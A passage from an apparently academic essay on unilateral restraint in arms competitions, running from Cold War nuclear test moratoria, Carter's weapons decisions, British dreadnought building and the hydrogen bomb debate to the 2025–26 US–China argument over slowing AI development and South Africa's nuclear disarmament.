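The leaders in Belgrade were milder. Homer Jack, who attended as an official observer for an American group that campaigned against nuclear tests, wrote in *Belgrade* that about two-thirds of the heads of state mentioned the Soviet tests. The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, deeply regretted them, and the presidents of Egypt and Ghana were shocked. President Josip Broz Tito of Yugoslavia could "understand the reasons" and objected more to the timing. Several speakers also criticised France, which had been testing in the Sahara. In the final declaration, the leaders asked all countries to resume the moratorium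 but did not mention who had broken it.

Jack called this a double standard and thought the conference would have been much more outspoken if the West had resumed first. He listed the explanations then in circulation. Some governments feared Soviet power or wanted aid from both blocs, and some found it hard to side with their former colonial rulers. Others believed that public criticism could change policy in a democracy but that only quiet diplomacy could work in Moscow. Nehru later suggested that African states cared most about tests in Africa. The delegates denied any double standard and insisted that they would have treated an American resumption the same way.

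Some evidence supports their denial. When the United States resumed testing in the atmosphere in April 1962, the responses of India, Egypt and Indonesia were even more restrained than Washington had expected. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27* gave several reasons, including that Moscow had broken the moratorium first and that the Americans had been reluctant to follow. The United States seems to have benefited from its patience after all, in that criticism was mild when it resumed testing.

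The United States might have gained more by waiting. On 5 September, after a third Soviet explosion, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The State Department's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1961) records that Rusk had asked to delay the announcement until the next morning "to get the Belgrade people out of town". The White House released the statement that afternoon, and it reached Belgrade in the conference's last hours. In November the UN General Assembly adopted an Indian resolution for a halt to all tests without inspections. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Kennedy* (Rusk, 1961) records the vote as 71 to 20, with the Soviet bloc and the Western nuclear powers both opposed.

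The Soviet Union's reputation suffered more in Washington. In a broadcast of March 1962 (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962), Kennedy vowed "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He argued that if the United States continued to refrain from testing, Soviet leaders would attribute this to "a failure of will", and friendly countries would lose faith in American judgement and weapons. His pledge of June 1963 was consistent with the vow because it covered only atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect.

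Jack Matlock, who advised President Ronald Reagan on Soviet affairs and later became ambassador in Moscow, wrote that many of Reagan's officials still recalled Khrushchev's sudden return to testing more than twenty years earlier and were determined "never to be taken in again". Bidgood and Revill quote him to explain why these officials distrusted any halt without verification. The officials' version of the story left out that the United States had declared itself free to test from 1960, and that Kennedy's defence secretary had recommended preparing to test a month before the Soviet announcement.

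### Carter and the B-1 bomber

Carter announced on 30 June 1977 that he would not put the B-1 bomber into production. He thought the country could do the job more cheaply by arming its existing B-52s with cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that could be launched from outside Soviet air defences. Work on the B-1 prototypes continued.

The bomber's supporters in Congress objected at once. One Republican congressman, Robert Dornan, imagined Moscow celebrating with vodka and caviar. Some members kept seeking money for more aircraft until early 1978. They complained that Carter had thrown away a weapon he could have traded for Soviet concessions in the SALT II talks. Their complaint was about the restraint itself, because nobody doubted what he had decided.

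The Soviet Union gave nothing in return for Carter's cancellation of the B-1. It kept working on a similar bomber, the Tu-160, which first flew in 1981. Carter had not asked for a response, and Soviet negotiators had little reason to be grateful, because they were trying to limit the cruise missiles he had chosen instead. He was blamed at home for disarming alone, even though he appeared abroad to be replacing one weapon with another. Reagan revived the B-1 in October 1981.

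### Giving up plutonium as an example

Carter's decision on plutonium was a purer case, because he meant other countries to copy it. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The plutonium can be used in other reactors or in bombs, and India used plutonium from a research reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. In April 1977 Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States. He hoped that if the country with the largest nuclear industry did without plutonium fuel, others would conclude that they could too.

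Japan and France did not. Both had little oil and saw plutonium as a way to depend less on imported energy. Japan was about to open a reprocessing plant at Tokai but needed American consent to run it because the fuel came from the United States. After months of argument, the two governments agreed in September 1977 to let the plant operate within limits. France was expanding its plant at La Hague and expected to earn money by treating other countries' fuel.

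Carter acknowledged that such countries had needs the United States did not share, and said he was not trying to impose his will on them. But American consent rights gave him a way to do so, and in 1978 Congress passed a law that required the government to seek stricter terms in its nuclear agreements. Japanese and French officials could see the policy less as a sacrifice than as pressure from a country with plenty of coal and uranium. Much of the burden fell on people who had not agreed to it, which was also Sur's point about refusals to sell.

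Other governments did show some restraint over exports. West Germany announced in June 1977 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, though it went ahead with an earlier deal with Brazil. France had adopted a similar policy in December 1976, before Carter took office, and it backed out of a contract with Pakistan in 1978. American diplomats had been pressing for these steps since before Carter's announcement, so little of this restraint can be credited to his example.

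At home, the nuclear industry and its allies in Congress attacked the deferral as a waste of American technology, and Congress kept paying for a plutonium-producing reactor that Carter wanted to cancel. Here too, the critics thought Carter's aims were clear but objected to the restraint itself. Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981.

### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb was a small hydrogen bomb that produced less blast and more radiation than other nuclear weapons of its size. NATO planners wanted it to kill Soviet tank crews. American newspapers publicised it in the summer of 1977 as a bomb that killed people and left buildings standing, and protests spread through Western Europe.

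Carter was unwilling to produce the neutron bomb unless European governments agreed to take it. They would therefore have to defend an unpopular weapon before he had committed himself to building it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, faced strong opposition in his own party and wanted at least one other country in mainland Europe to accept it too. *The Neutron Bomb Affair*, a working paper based on Dutch, German and American documents, identifies the Netherlands as the weak link in the alliance's plans. By early 1978 diplomats had nevertheless found a way to proceed.

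On 7 April 1978 Carter deferred production of enhanced radiation weapons. He tied the final decision to whether the Soviet Union showed restraint in its own forces (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*). He also ordered that new warheads be designed so that the enhanced radiation components could be added later.

Time's *More fallout from the nondecision on the neutron weapon* reported that relations between the United States and West Germany were at their worst since the Second World War. Schmidt and his officials thought Carter's wavering confirmed their doubts about his ability to lead the alliance, but Schmidt supported Carter in public. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he telephoned Carter to say that he had defended them both in parliament against "harsh criticism by the opposition" and had won by fifteen votes, more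 than his normal majority.

Many accounts attribute Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb to indecision. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* describes almost a year of "waffling". Viola disagrees in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, a dissertation that draws on recently declassified documents. He argues that Carter deferred the weapon because he judged that its political disadvantages outweighed its military value, though Carter had let contradictory ideas get in the way of his policy.

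Even if Viola is right, Schmidt had good grounds for complaint. He could not see Carter's private reasoning, only that Carter had asked for his help and then made it pointless. If Carter had refused the weapon in the summer of 1977, Schmidt would not have had to defend it. Many West German voters disliked the bomb and had no reason to resent its postponement. Carter's reputation therefore suffered mainly because he asked for help before he postponed the bomb, and the damage was more to his reputation for reliability and competence than to his reputation for standing up to Moscow.

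Later that April the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered a kind of reciprocation, saying that the Soviet Union would not build neutron bombs unless the United States did. Carter replied that the offer meant little, since NATO did not have the masses of tanks that would make such a weapon useful to the Soviets. Carter's own restraint was also more limited than it appeared. In March 1980 he told the Bavarian leader Franz Josef Strauss that the United States was still making parts for the weapon. In 1981 Reagan decided to produce it and keep it in storage.

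### Gorbachev's nineteen months without tests

Gorbachev proposed a joint halt to nuclear testing in a letter to Reagan in June 1985. When that failed, he paused Soviet testing alone, starting on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The pause was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States also stopped testing. He extended it in January, May and August 1986 and again in January 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests during the pause. After an American test in February 1987, the Soviet Union resumed its own.

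The Reagan administration's first reason for discounting the pause was how Gorbachev announced it. He wrote to Reagan on 28 July, and the Soviet news agency TASS and national television announced the decision the next day. Bidgood and Revill found that the one day's notice encouraged a widespread view in the administration that Gorbachev was making a "grandstand call". Matlock explained that when the Soviets did not expect agreement, they usually went public at the same time as they made an official approach.

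The Americans did much the same, using the day to prepare an invitation for Soviet experts to measure a nuclear test in Nevada. An internal paper urged sending it immediately "so we can announce it as a counter to the Soviet ploy", and a White House spokesman described it to reporters shortly before Gorbachev's decision became public. TASS called the invitation a distraction. Each government dismissed the other's offer as publicity within hours of receiving it, although the Nevada visit was a serious idea that Reagan had first raised in 1984.

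A second reason was the belief that the Soviets had nothing left to test. Some American officials thought the Soviets had carried out an unusually large number of explosions just before the pause. Reagan told reporters that they had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would leave the United States unable to catch up. Reagan's large programme to renew the American arsenal, launched in 1981, was still under way, while the Soviet programme had slowed. Even if Gorbachev was sincere, an equal halt would have interfered more with American plans.

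The third reason was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, some of them in space. One idea under study was a laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which could not be developed without tests. Some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to stop this work. Their suspicion had some basis, since a Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit of October 1986 noted that limits on testing could hold back American directed-energy weapons. Gorbachev may have wanted both to obstruct the programme and to slow the arms race.

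The pause worked better on people outside the administration. It improved the Soviet image among Western publics and also impressed a few of Reagan's officials, according to a 1990 study by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman that Bidgood and Revill cite. In the summer of 1986 the Soviet government let scientists working with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up earthquake detectors near its main test site. That August the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest American tests. It dropped the measure in October, before Reagan left for Reykjavik, so the Soviet gain in public opinion did not prevent any American tests.

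The two governments made progress by working on verification, the issue that negotiators had failed to resolve between 1958 and 1961. Their experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and in September 1987 the governments agreed to open full negotiations on testing. In January 1988 each side visited the other's test site, and later that year they measured each other's explosions in a joint experiment. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions.

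Bidgood and Revill think the pause helped by reviving the subject. But the talks followed the American agenda. Reagan had wanted to verify the existing limits better, while Gorbachev had wanted to end testing. Wider relations were also improving, so the two leaders might have reached the same results without the pause.

### Did Washington put restraint down to circumstance?

American reactions to the Soviet Union appear to fit Mercer's theory that observers attribute only a rival's unwelcome acts to its character. Eisenhower and Reagan each explained a Soviet halt in testing by pointing out that the Soviets had just finished a test series, and Carter attributed Brezhnev's promise to a lack of need. In April 1961 American intelligence concluded that the Soviets had probably not cheated on the moratorium, and attributed this to the political damage they would suffer if caught. But when the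 Soviets resumed testing that September, Kennedy's *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council* (1961) called it "atomic blackmail", and for a generation officials treated the resumption as a guide to Soviet conduct.

West German officials also reacted as the theory suggests an ally would. They disliked how Carter had handled the neutron bomb and took it as evidence of his character.

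Many of these explanations were at least partly true. The Soviet Union had just finished a large series of tests in March 1958, and it did have few uses for a neutron bomb. An unbiased observer would have noticed the same things. The omission in Eisenhower's letter is a better sign of bias. He mentioned the finished tests, which made the Soviet halt look like a small sacrifice, but not the Soviet lag in weapons design, which made the sacrifice look larger. Because a ban would have preserved the American lead, CNA finds it puzzling that the Soviets proposed a halt in 1958 at all.

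American officials could also explain bad behaviour by circumstance when writing for each other. The intelligence estimate of September 1961 described the Soviets as ruthless, but it also explained in some detail the military and political pressures behind the new tests. The talk of blackmail was meant for the public. Historians who rely on speeches may therefore overstate how closely officials' thinking fit Mercer's pattern.

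An unflattering explanation of a rival's restraint did not determine how a government responded. Eisenhower distrusted the Soviet testing halt of 1958 but joined it within months because he thought a pause would serve American interests. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security. On that view, better evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity in stopping Soviet tests would not have produced an American halt.

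The testing pause could still change how people saw Gorbachev. If the Soviets had already finished their tests, that could easily explain a pause of five months. The explanation was less convincing after nineteen months, when the United States had carried out more than 20 tests and the Soviet military none. Alan Collins, whom Bidgood and Revill also cite, argues that this persistence in the face of American refusals began to reduce Western distrust.

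## Decisions to race for fear of falling behind

Leaders who reject restraint usually say that their country would fall behind. They may fear that a stronger rival could win a war or get its way by threats, that their country would lose the prestige of ranking first, or that voters would blame them for the gap, whether or not it does any military harm. Leaders rarely separate these fears in their speeches, although each fear needs a different remedy. A matching halt by the rival would ease fears about security, but it would not satisfy people who mainly want their country to be first.

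All three fears influenced Britain's return to rapid battleship building in 1909 and President Harry Truman's decision in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb. They also appear in the American argument since 2025 that slowing artificial intelligence development would give China the lead.

### Britain's smaller battleship programmes

Henry Campbell-Bannerman's Liberal government took office in December 1905, hoping to spend less on weapons and more on social reform. The new prime minister thought restraint would raise Britain's standing. In a speech that month he asked what nobler role the country could play than to place itself "at the head of a league of peace".

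The previous Conservative government had planned to start building four large armoured ships a year. In July 1906 the Liberals cut that year's programme to three. They said they would start only two the following year, and add a third if the coming peace conference at The Hague produced no agreement on arms.

Campbell-Bannerman defended the offer in a magazine article in March 1907. He argued that other countries knew the British navy threatened nobody, and pointed to the cuts as proof of good faith. Assuming that others recognise one's peaceful intentions is the central mistake in Jervis's spiral model. Many Germans saw the world's largest naval power proposing to freeze the rankings while it was ahead. Britain had also just launched HMS Dreadnought, which was so much faster and more heavily armed than earlier battleships that it made them obsolete.

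The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, announced in April 1907 that Germany would not discuss arms limits at the Hague peace conference. Britain settled for a resolution that asked governments to study the question, and offered to exchange naval building plans each year with any willing power. The delegates spent less than half an hour on the subject. Britain also refused to give up its right to seize enemy merchant ships in wartime, which made it easier for Germans to doubt that Britain was sacrificing anything.

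In November 1907 the German government published a bill to replace its battleships after 20 years instead of 25. Parliament passed it the following spring. The new law raised the building rate to four large ships a year until 1911, after which it was to fall to two.

The table counts the dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers in each year's programme.

| Programme | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
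| 1906–07 | 3 | 2 |
| 1907–08 | 3 | 3 |
| 1908–09 | 2 | 4 |
| 1909–10 | 8 | 4 |

Over the first three years Germany started nine ships and Britain eight. Britain still led, because it had begun four in 1905, but its lead was shrinking in the only type of ship that now seemed to matter.

### The naval scare of 1909

In the winter of 1908 the Admiralty received reports that German shipyards were collecting materials early and might be building faster than Germany's naval law allowed. Reginald McKenna, the minister for the navy, asked for six new battleships. David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, who wanted the money for social reform, offered four. The prime minister, H. H. Asquith, proposed four at once and another four if they proved necessary.

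In March 1909 ministers told the House of Commons that Germany might have as many as 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The Conservative leader, Arthur Balfour, thought it could have 21 or more. His party campaigned with the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and held the Croydon seat with a much larger majority. In July the government agreed to build the second four of the eight ships, citing new Italian and Austrian battleships as well as the German ones.

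Germany actually had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, and Britain had 15. The British suspicions had some basis, because Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had promised contracts for two ships before parliament approved the money. But he had not completed any ships ahead of schedule.

The Liberals' restraint hurt them at home, although the damage is hard to measure. They easily defeated a motion of censure. They lost more than a hundred seats at the election of January 1910, but that campaign was mainly about the power of the House of Lords and Lloyd George's new taxes, which were partly needed to pay for the battleships. Some voters were annoyed that the government had built too little, and many Liberals resented the naval increase when it gave in.

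The cuts did not reduce the size of the fleet for long. At four ships a year, the Conservative plan would have produced 16 between 1906 and 1910, the same number the Liberals ordered. The Liberals had only delayed the spending, and then had to pay for eight ships in one year while the opposition took credit.

### Was Germany answering Britain?

British Conservatives thought the lesson was clear, because Britain had held back and Germany had built faster. Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, had already made the general argument in a memorandum of January 1907, which compared giving way to Germany with paying a blackmailer. He thought Germans would give up the naval contest only once they saw Britain build two ships for every one of theirs.

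The German historian Volker Berghahn undermined this account in *Der Tirpitz-Plan* (1971), a study based on German naval records. In his view, Tirpitz had wanted since the 1890s to make shipbuilding so regular that parliament could no longer interfere with it. A fleet of 60 large ships, each replaced after 20 years, would require three new ones every year indefinitely. Berghahn also saw the fleet as a way to rally middle-class Germans behind the monarchy. Shortening the life of the ships was a step towards the long-held aim of regular shipbuilding, and the election of a more nationalist parliament in January 1907 made it easier to take.

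The dates at least partly support Berghahn. Britain made its deepest cut, to two ships, early in 1908, after the Germans had published their bill, so Tirpitz cannot have been responding to that cut. But he knew about the milder cuts of 1906 and 1907 and had long expected British taxpayers to tire of the contest, so the Liberals may have encouraged him in a plan he already had.

There is also some doubt about whether Britain was making a gesture. Jon Sumida, in *In Defence of Naval Supremacy* (1989), stresses how much the need to save money shaped British naval policy in these years, so German officials who attributed the cuts to financial strain were partly right.

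For Germany, prestige was probably a larger obstacle than security. In August 1908 a British diplomat, Charles Hardinge, urged Kaiser Wilhelm II to slow Germany's naval programme. By his own account, the Kaiser replied that he would rather fight, because it was "a question of national honour and dignity". Even if Britain had offered to cut its own fleet further, any request that Germany build less would still have offended him.

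### The case against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, several years earlier than most American officials expected. Some scientists and politicians wanted to answer with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic explosion to set off a far larger one. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked for an opinion from its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The eight members who met that October all opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon.

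Their case against developing the Super was partly practical. They thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of success within five years, but would use reactor capacity that could otherwise produce more atomic bombs. They recommended expanding the existing arsenal and developing smaller weapons for the battlefield. If the Soviets built and used a Super, they argued, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

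Six members, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, also objected on moral and political grounds. They thought the bomb's unlimited power could make it a weapon of genocide and that owning it would harm America's image around the world. They wanted the United States never to produce it, and argued that by refusing, the country could set limits on war "by example".

The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, condemned the bomb in even stronger language but proposed conditional restraint, while the majority favoured renouncing it regardless of the Soviet reply. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the bomb. If somebody broke the pledge, the United States could start its own programme. They argued that no inspectors would be needed at first, because a country could not finish such a weapon without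 a test, which others could probably detect.

### Strauss, the Joint Chiefs and Truman

The commission voted three to two against the bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the two dissenters, wrote to Truman in November that it was "unwise to renounce, unilaterally, any weapon" an enemy could be expected to have. He doubted that moral arguments would move a government of atheists. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had similar doubts about Oppenheimer's case. According to his adviser Gordon Arneson, he asked how one could persuade "a paranoid adversary to disarm 'by example'".

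The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who led the armed forces, replied to the committee in January 1950. They thought it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They called renunciation "foolhardy altruism" and warned that other countries might see it as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons, and would then realign themselves to America's disadvantage. Instead of improving the world's opinion of the United States, as the committee had expected, the chiefs thought restraint would frighten the countries that relied on American protection.

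Neither side had much evidence. The chiefs had not shown that any ally would change sides over a weapon that nobody yet had, and much depended on how Washington explained its decision. If the president had renounced the weapon and announced more atomic bombs at the same time, as the committee's advice implied, few people would have thought he was preparing to disarm.

By then the dispute was also public. A senator had mentioned the secret project on television in November, and members of Congress were demanding the bomb. On 31 January Truman met Acheson, the defence secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, for about seven minutes. Truman reportedly asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when his advisers agreed that they could, he said there was no choice. That is the security argument, but Lilienthal also recorded Truman saying that people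 were so excited that he had no real alternative. A few days later Truman told a member of his staff that the country needed the bomb, if only to bargain with the Russians.

Truman approved further work on the hydrogen bomb, not a finished weapon, and could have used the following years to seek an agreement. But after he announced the decision, stopping would have meant admitting that the country did not need a bomb he had just called necessary.

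### Would Stalin have stopped?

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenty Beria, from building it. He thought they would have seen an American halt as either a deceitful manoeuvre or a sign of "stupidity or weakness". In either case, they would have tried to avoid the trap and exploit the mistake.

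Sakharov's judgement deserves weight because he worked on the programme and had no reason by then to flatter American hawks. It also fits the dates, since he joined a Soviet group working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, well before Truman's decision. But he was a young physicist who took no part in Stalin's political decisions, so he was inferring how Stalin would have reacted to an offer that nobody made.

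In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, accepted that the Soviets might well have developed a hydrogen bomb even if the United States had held back. But he argued that if the United States had waited for a Soviet test before starting work on its own, it would have lagged briefly at worst. The United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a force of about 10 million tons of TNT. The Soviets tested a much smaller device in August 1953 and did not test one of comparable design until November 1955. The United States also had more than a thousand atomic bombs by 1953, and in 1952 it had tested one with a force of 500,000 tons.

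If York is right, Sakharov was correct about Stalin's contempt, but that contempt would have done the United States little harm because Stalin would still have faced the same bombers. York, however, knew how the race had turned out, whereas in 1950 nobody could assure Truman that the Soviets were not already two years ahead.

In *Danger and Survival* (1988), a history of nuclear decisions, McGeorge Bundy criticised Truman for never exploring a joint ban on testing the hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi's proposal for such a ban required Stalin to prefer a world in which neither side had the weapon, and to know that an illegal test would set off an American programme. He did not have to be impressed by American goodness. Thomas Schelling later described restraint in much the same way. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, urged the government to postpone the 1952 test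 and seek an agreement first, but the government went ahead. Stalin died four months after the test. His successors might have been easier to deal with, but by then the United States had already shown that the bomb would work.

The committee had written about the hopes of mankind, but Sakharov and Acheson answered the majority's argument as though the example of renunciation was meant only for Moscow. American officials hardly examined how India, Sweden or American voters would have judged a renunciation, which is a separate question from what Stalin would have done.

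### Winning the AI race as American policy

In January 2025, days after returning to office, President Donald Trump made it official policy to enhance America's "global AI dominance". His vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris the next month that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The administration's plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, treated security, rank and commercial success together, predicting that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits.

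Critics of a pause used the same reasoning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. In a reply quoted by Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited the head of the Chinese firm Alibaba, who in September had announced a plan for superintelligence and more than $53 billion in investment.

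Alibaba's plan is good evidence that a Chinese firm wanted to build such systems, but weaker evidence that China would refuse a ban that applied to everyone. The statement had not asked the United States to stop alone. Opponents of restraint often treat a proposal for a joint halt as a proposal for a unilateral one, because a unilateral halt is the easiest version to attack.

Trump has not treated every Chinese gain as a danger. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to Chinese customers. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology and earn money for American firms. The policy may be sound, but a government concerned only with military security would have found it harder to accept.

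Chinese officials talk about leadership differently. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation and warned against letting the technology become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He presented China as the defender of countries that the leading powers might leave behind. This approach, which did not require Chinese laboratories to slow down, resembles what Larson and Shevchenko called social creativity, the attempt to win status by a different standard.

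### Two governments reject the same proposal

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced models, and the heads of several rival firms agreed. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that within days Trump had described the campaign as a conspiracy that benefited China, and Chinese state media had called it an American strategy to contain China.

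On 13 September, Trump said that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning about things that he said would not happen. He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he used harsher language, calling the danger to humanity a "HOAX" and writing that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

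ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. This question makes the firms sound foolish, and the talk of conspiracy makes them sound dishonest. Sakharov had expected Stalin to move between the same two explanations.

On 14 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt efforts to govern AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as his response to the firms. Guo did not say whether Chinese companies should slow down.

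Asked again the next day, he was less dismissive of the risks. He said AI's speed made it more important to strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control", and pointed to an updated Chinese framework for managing AI risks released that Monday. He also said no single country or company could solve the problem and the United Nations should be the main forum. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) gives the fuller answer. The answer let China appear responsible while rejecting the idea that American firms should set the terms.

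*US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who thought that Trump and the firms both wanted to contain China and differed only over the method. The article described Amodei's essay as an attempt to protect the American lead.

Each government's reading had some basis in the proposal. China would catch up if American firms slowed and Chinese ones did not, as Trump feared. If everyone slowed at the same rate, the United States would stay ahead, and the Chinese experts objected to this. The Germans had made the same complaint in 1907, that the leader in a race was proposing to fix everyone's place in it. Amodei was asking for coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then with governments such as China's, which he admitted would be difficult.

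Foreign reactions did not all favour restraint. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, argued that Trump and his allies were isolated in wanting faster development without government rules, and contrasted Trump even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. But Hsiao reported that European governments said halting AI was not an option. A government can support rules for AI and still refuse to stop building it, so Trump was more isolated over regulation than over the race itself.

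### Which loss do officials fear?

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the security argument most directly. He accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat". Two days later, according to Qi, he ruled out a moratorium for the same reason and said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Amodei had tried to meet this objection in the essay, arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts. He compared this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side able to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect, because those treaties bound both sides, and each could count the other's missile silos by satellite. Even if Amodei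 is right about security, he offers little to someone who values being first for its own sake. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" without specifying what the winner gets, so it is difficult to show that a smaller lead would be enough.

The effects of the fear of blame are harder to predict than they were in 1909, because American voters could punish leaders for either racing or holding back. AI was an issue in the November 2026 elections, and people in both parties were complaining about data centres, electricity bills and lost farmland. Former president Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on AI safety. Polls found many voters willing to accept stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead.

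A slowdown could also have brought blame for economic harm. Connor Martin noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the week of the firms' appeals, and that AI investment might reach 2.5 percent of American output the following year. For Asquith's government, by contrast, restraint saved money because battleships meant higher taxes.

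Trump accepted some limits on AI companies. He boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and it had temporarily banned one of the firm's advanced models. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. Ordering a ban himself can look like strength, even if it delays an American product, but agreeing to a delay requested by companies and safety campaigners can look like a concession. His objection to such a delay may have been partly about who would get the credit for restraint.

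Less than two weeks after calling the risks a hoax, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two governments described the agreement in almost the same words, though the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

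In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted them to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", a phrase that treats caution as part of being a great power. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, however, that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither the channel nor the talks required either government to slow its companies, so they did not test Trump's reluctance.

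## Nuclear renunciation and state pledges since the Cold War

In 1950 the American Joint Chiefs could only guess how other countries would treat a state that gave up a weapon its rivals kept. Since the Cold War, several states have done this. South Africa, Ukraine and Libya gave up nuclear weapons or efforts to build them, and each soon gained diplomatically. After Russia invaded Ukraine and NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, many people came to see Ukraine's and Libya's decisions as mistakes. Governments have also made narrower pledges about tests, missiles and mines. These have drawn less attention, but it is easier to count the states that copied them.

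### South Africa's secret disarmament

South Africa's apartheid government secretly built and then dismantled six nuclear weapons, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In July 1991 it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a country without nuclear weapons and opened its facilities to inspectors, but did not tell them about the bombs. South African History Online reports that the government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents and at first hoped never to admit the programme had existed. Growing international scrutiny made that impossible, and President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993.

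Secret disarmament could not improve South Africa's reputation, but de Klerk had a domestic reason to delay announcing it. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian notes that he waited until after the whites-only referendum of March 1992, and attributes the delay to his fear of further antagonising conservatives, who already objected to his reforms and defence cuts.

South Africa's disclosure showed that its government had deceived other countries for years. But it also let inspectors check the government's account against production records, and they found no sign that South Africa had kept any weapons material back.

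Ending apartheid did more for South Africa's international standing than giving up its nuclear weapons did. The UN Security Council kept its arms embargo for over a year after President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the disarmament in a March 1993 speech. It lifted the embargo in May 1994, a few weeks after the election that brought Nelson Mandela to power.

Mandela's government then drew on South Africa's record of nuclear disarmament at the 1995 conference where NPT members had to decide whether to extend the treaty permanently or for a limited time. The Non-Aligned Movement, in which the new government wanted to establish itself, firmly opposed a permanent extension. South Africa supported one anyway, and proposed combining it with a set of disarmament principles and stronger reviews. The conference adopted the permanent extension without a vote.

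Morojele (1995), in *A Crisis of Identity?*, reported both praise for South Africa's consensus-building and criticism that it had bowed to American pressure. Onderco and Van Wyk (2019), in *Birth of a norm champion*, think earlier scholars overstated that pressure and neglected the domestic side of the decision. They trace the country's special position in 1995 partly to its renunciation and partly to Mandela. Du Preez (2026), in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, credits the vision of one diplomat, Peter Goosen. South Africa could hardly have played this role if it had still had the bomb or still been under apartheid.

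South Africa's new government received credit for nuclear disarmament carried out by the regime it had fought. The South African commentator Terence McNamee objected to this, Inter Press Service reported. He wrote that the country that disarmed was "an international pariah, mercifully now extinct", and that not even Mandela had known about the disarmament before March 1993. McNamee also supposed that President Jacob Zuma, like most of his senior colleagues, believed the old regime had destroyed the bombs to keep them from the African National Congress. If they were right, the motive was not admirable. Other governments still credited the country, perhaps because its new leaders kept to the decision.

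### Ukraine and the Budapest promises

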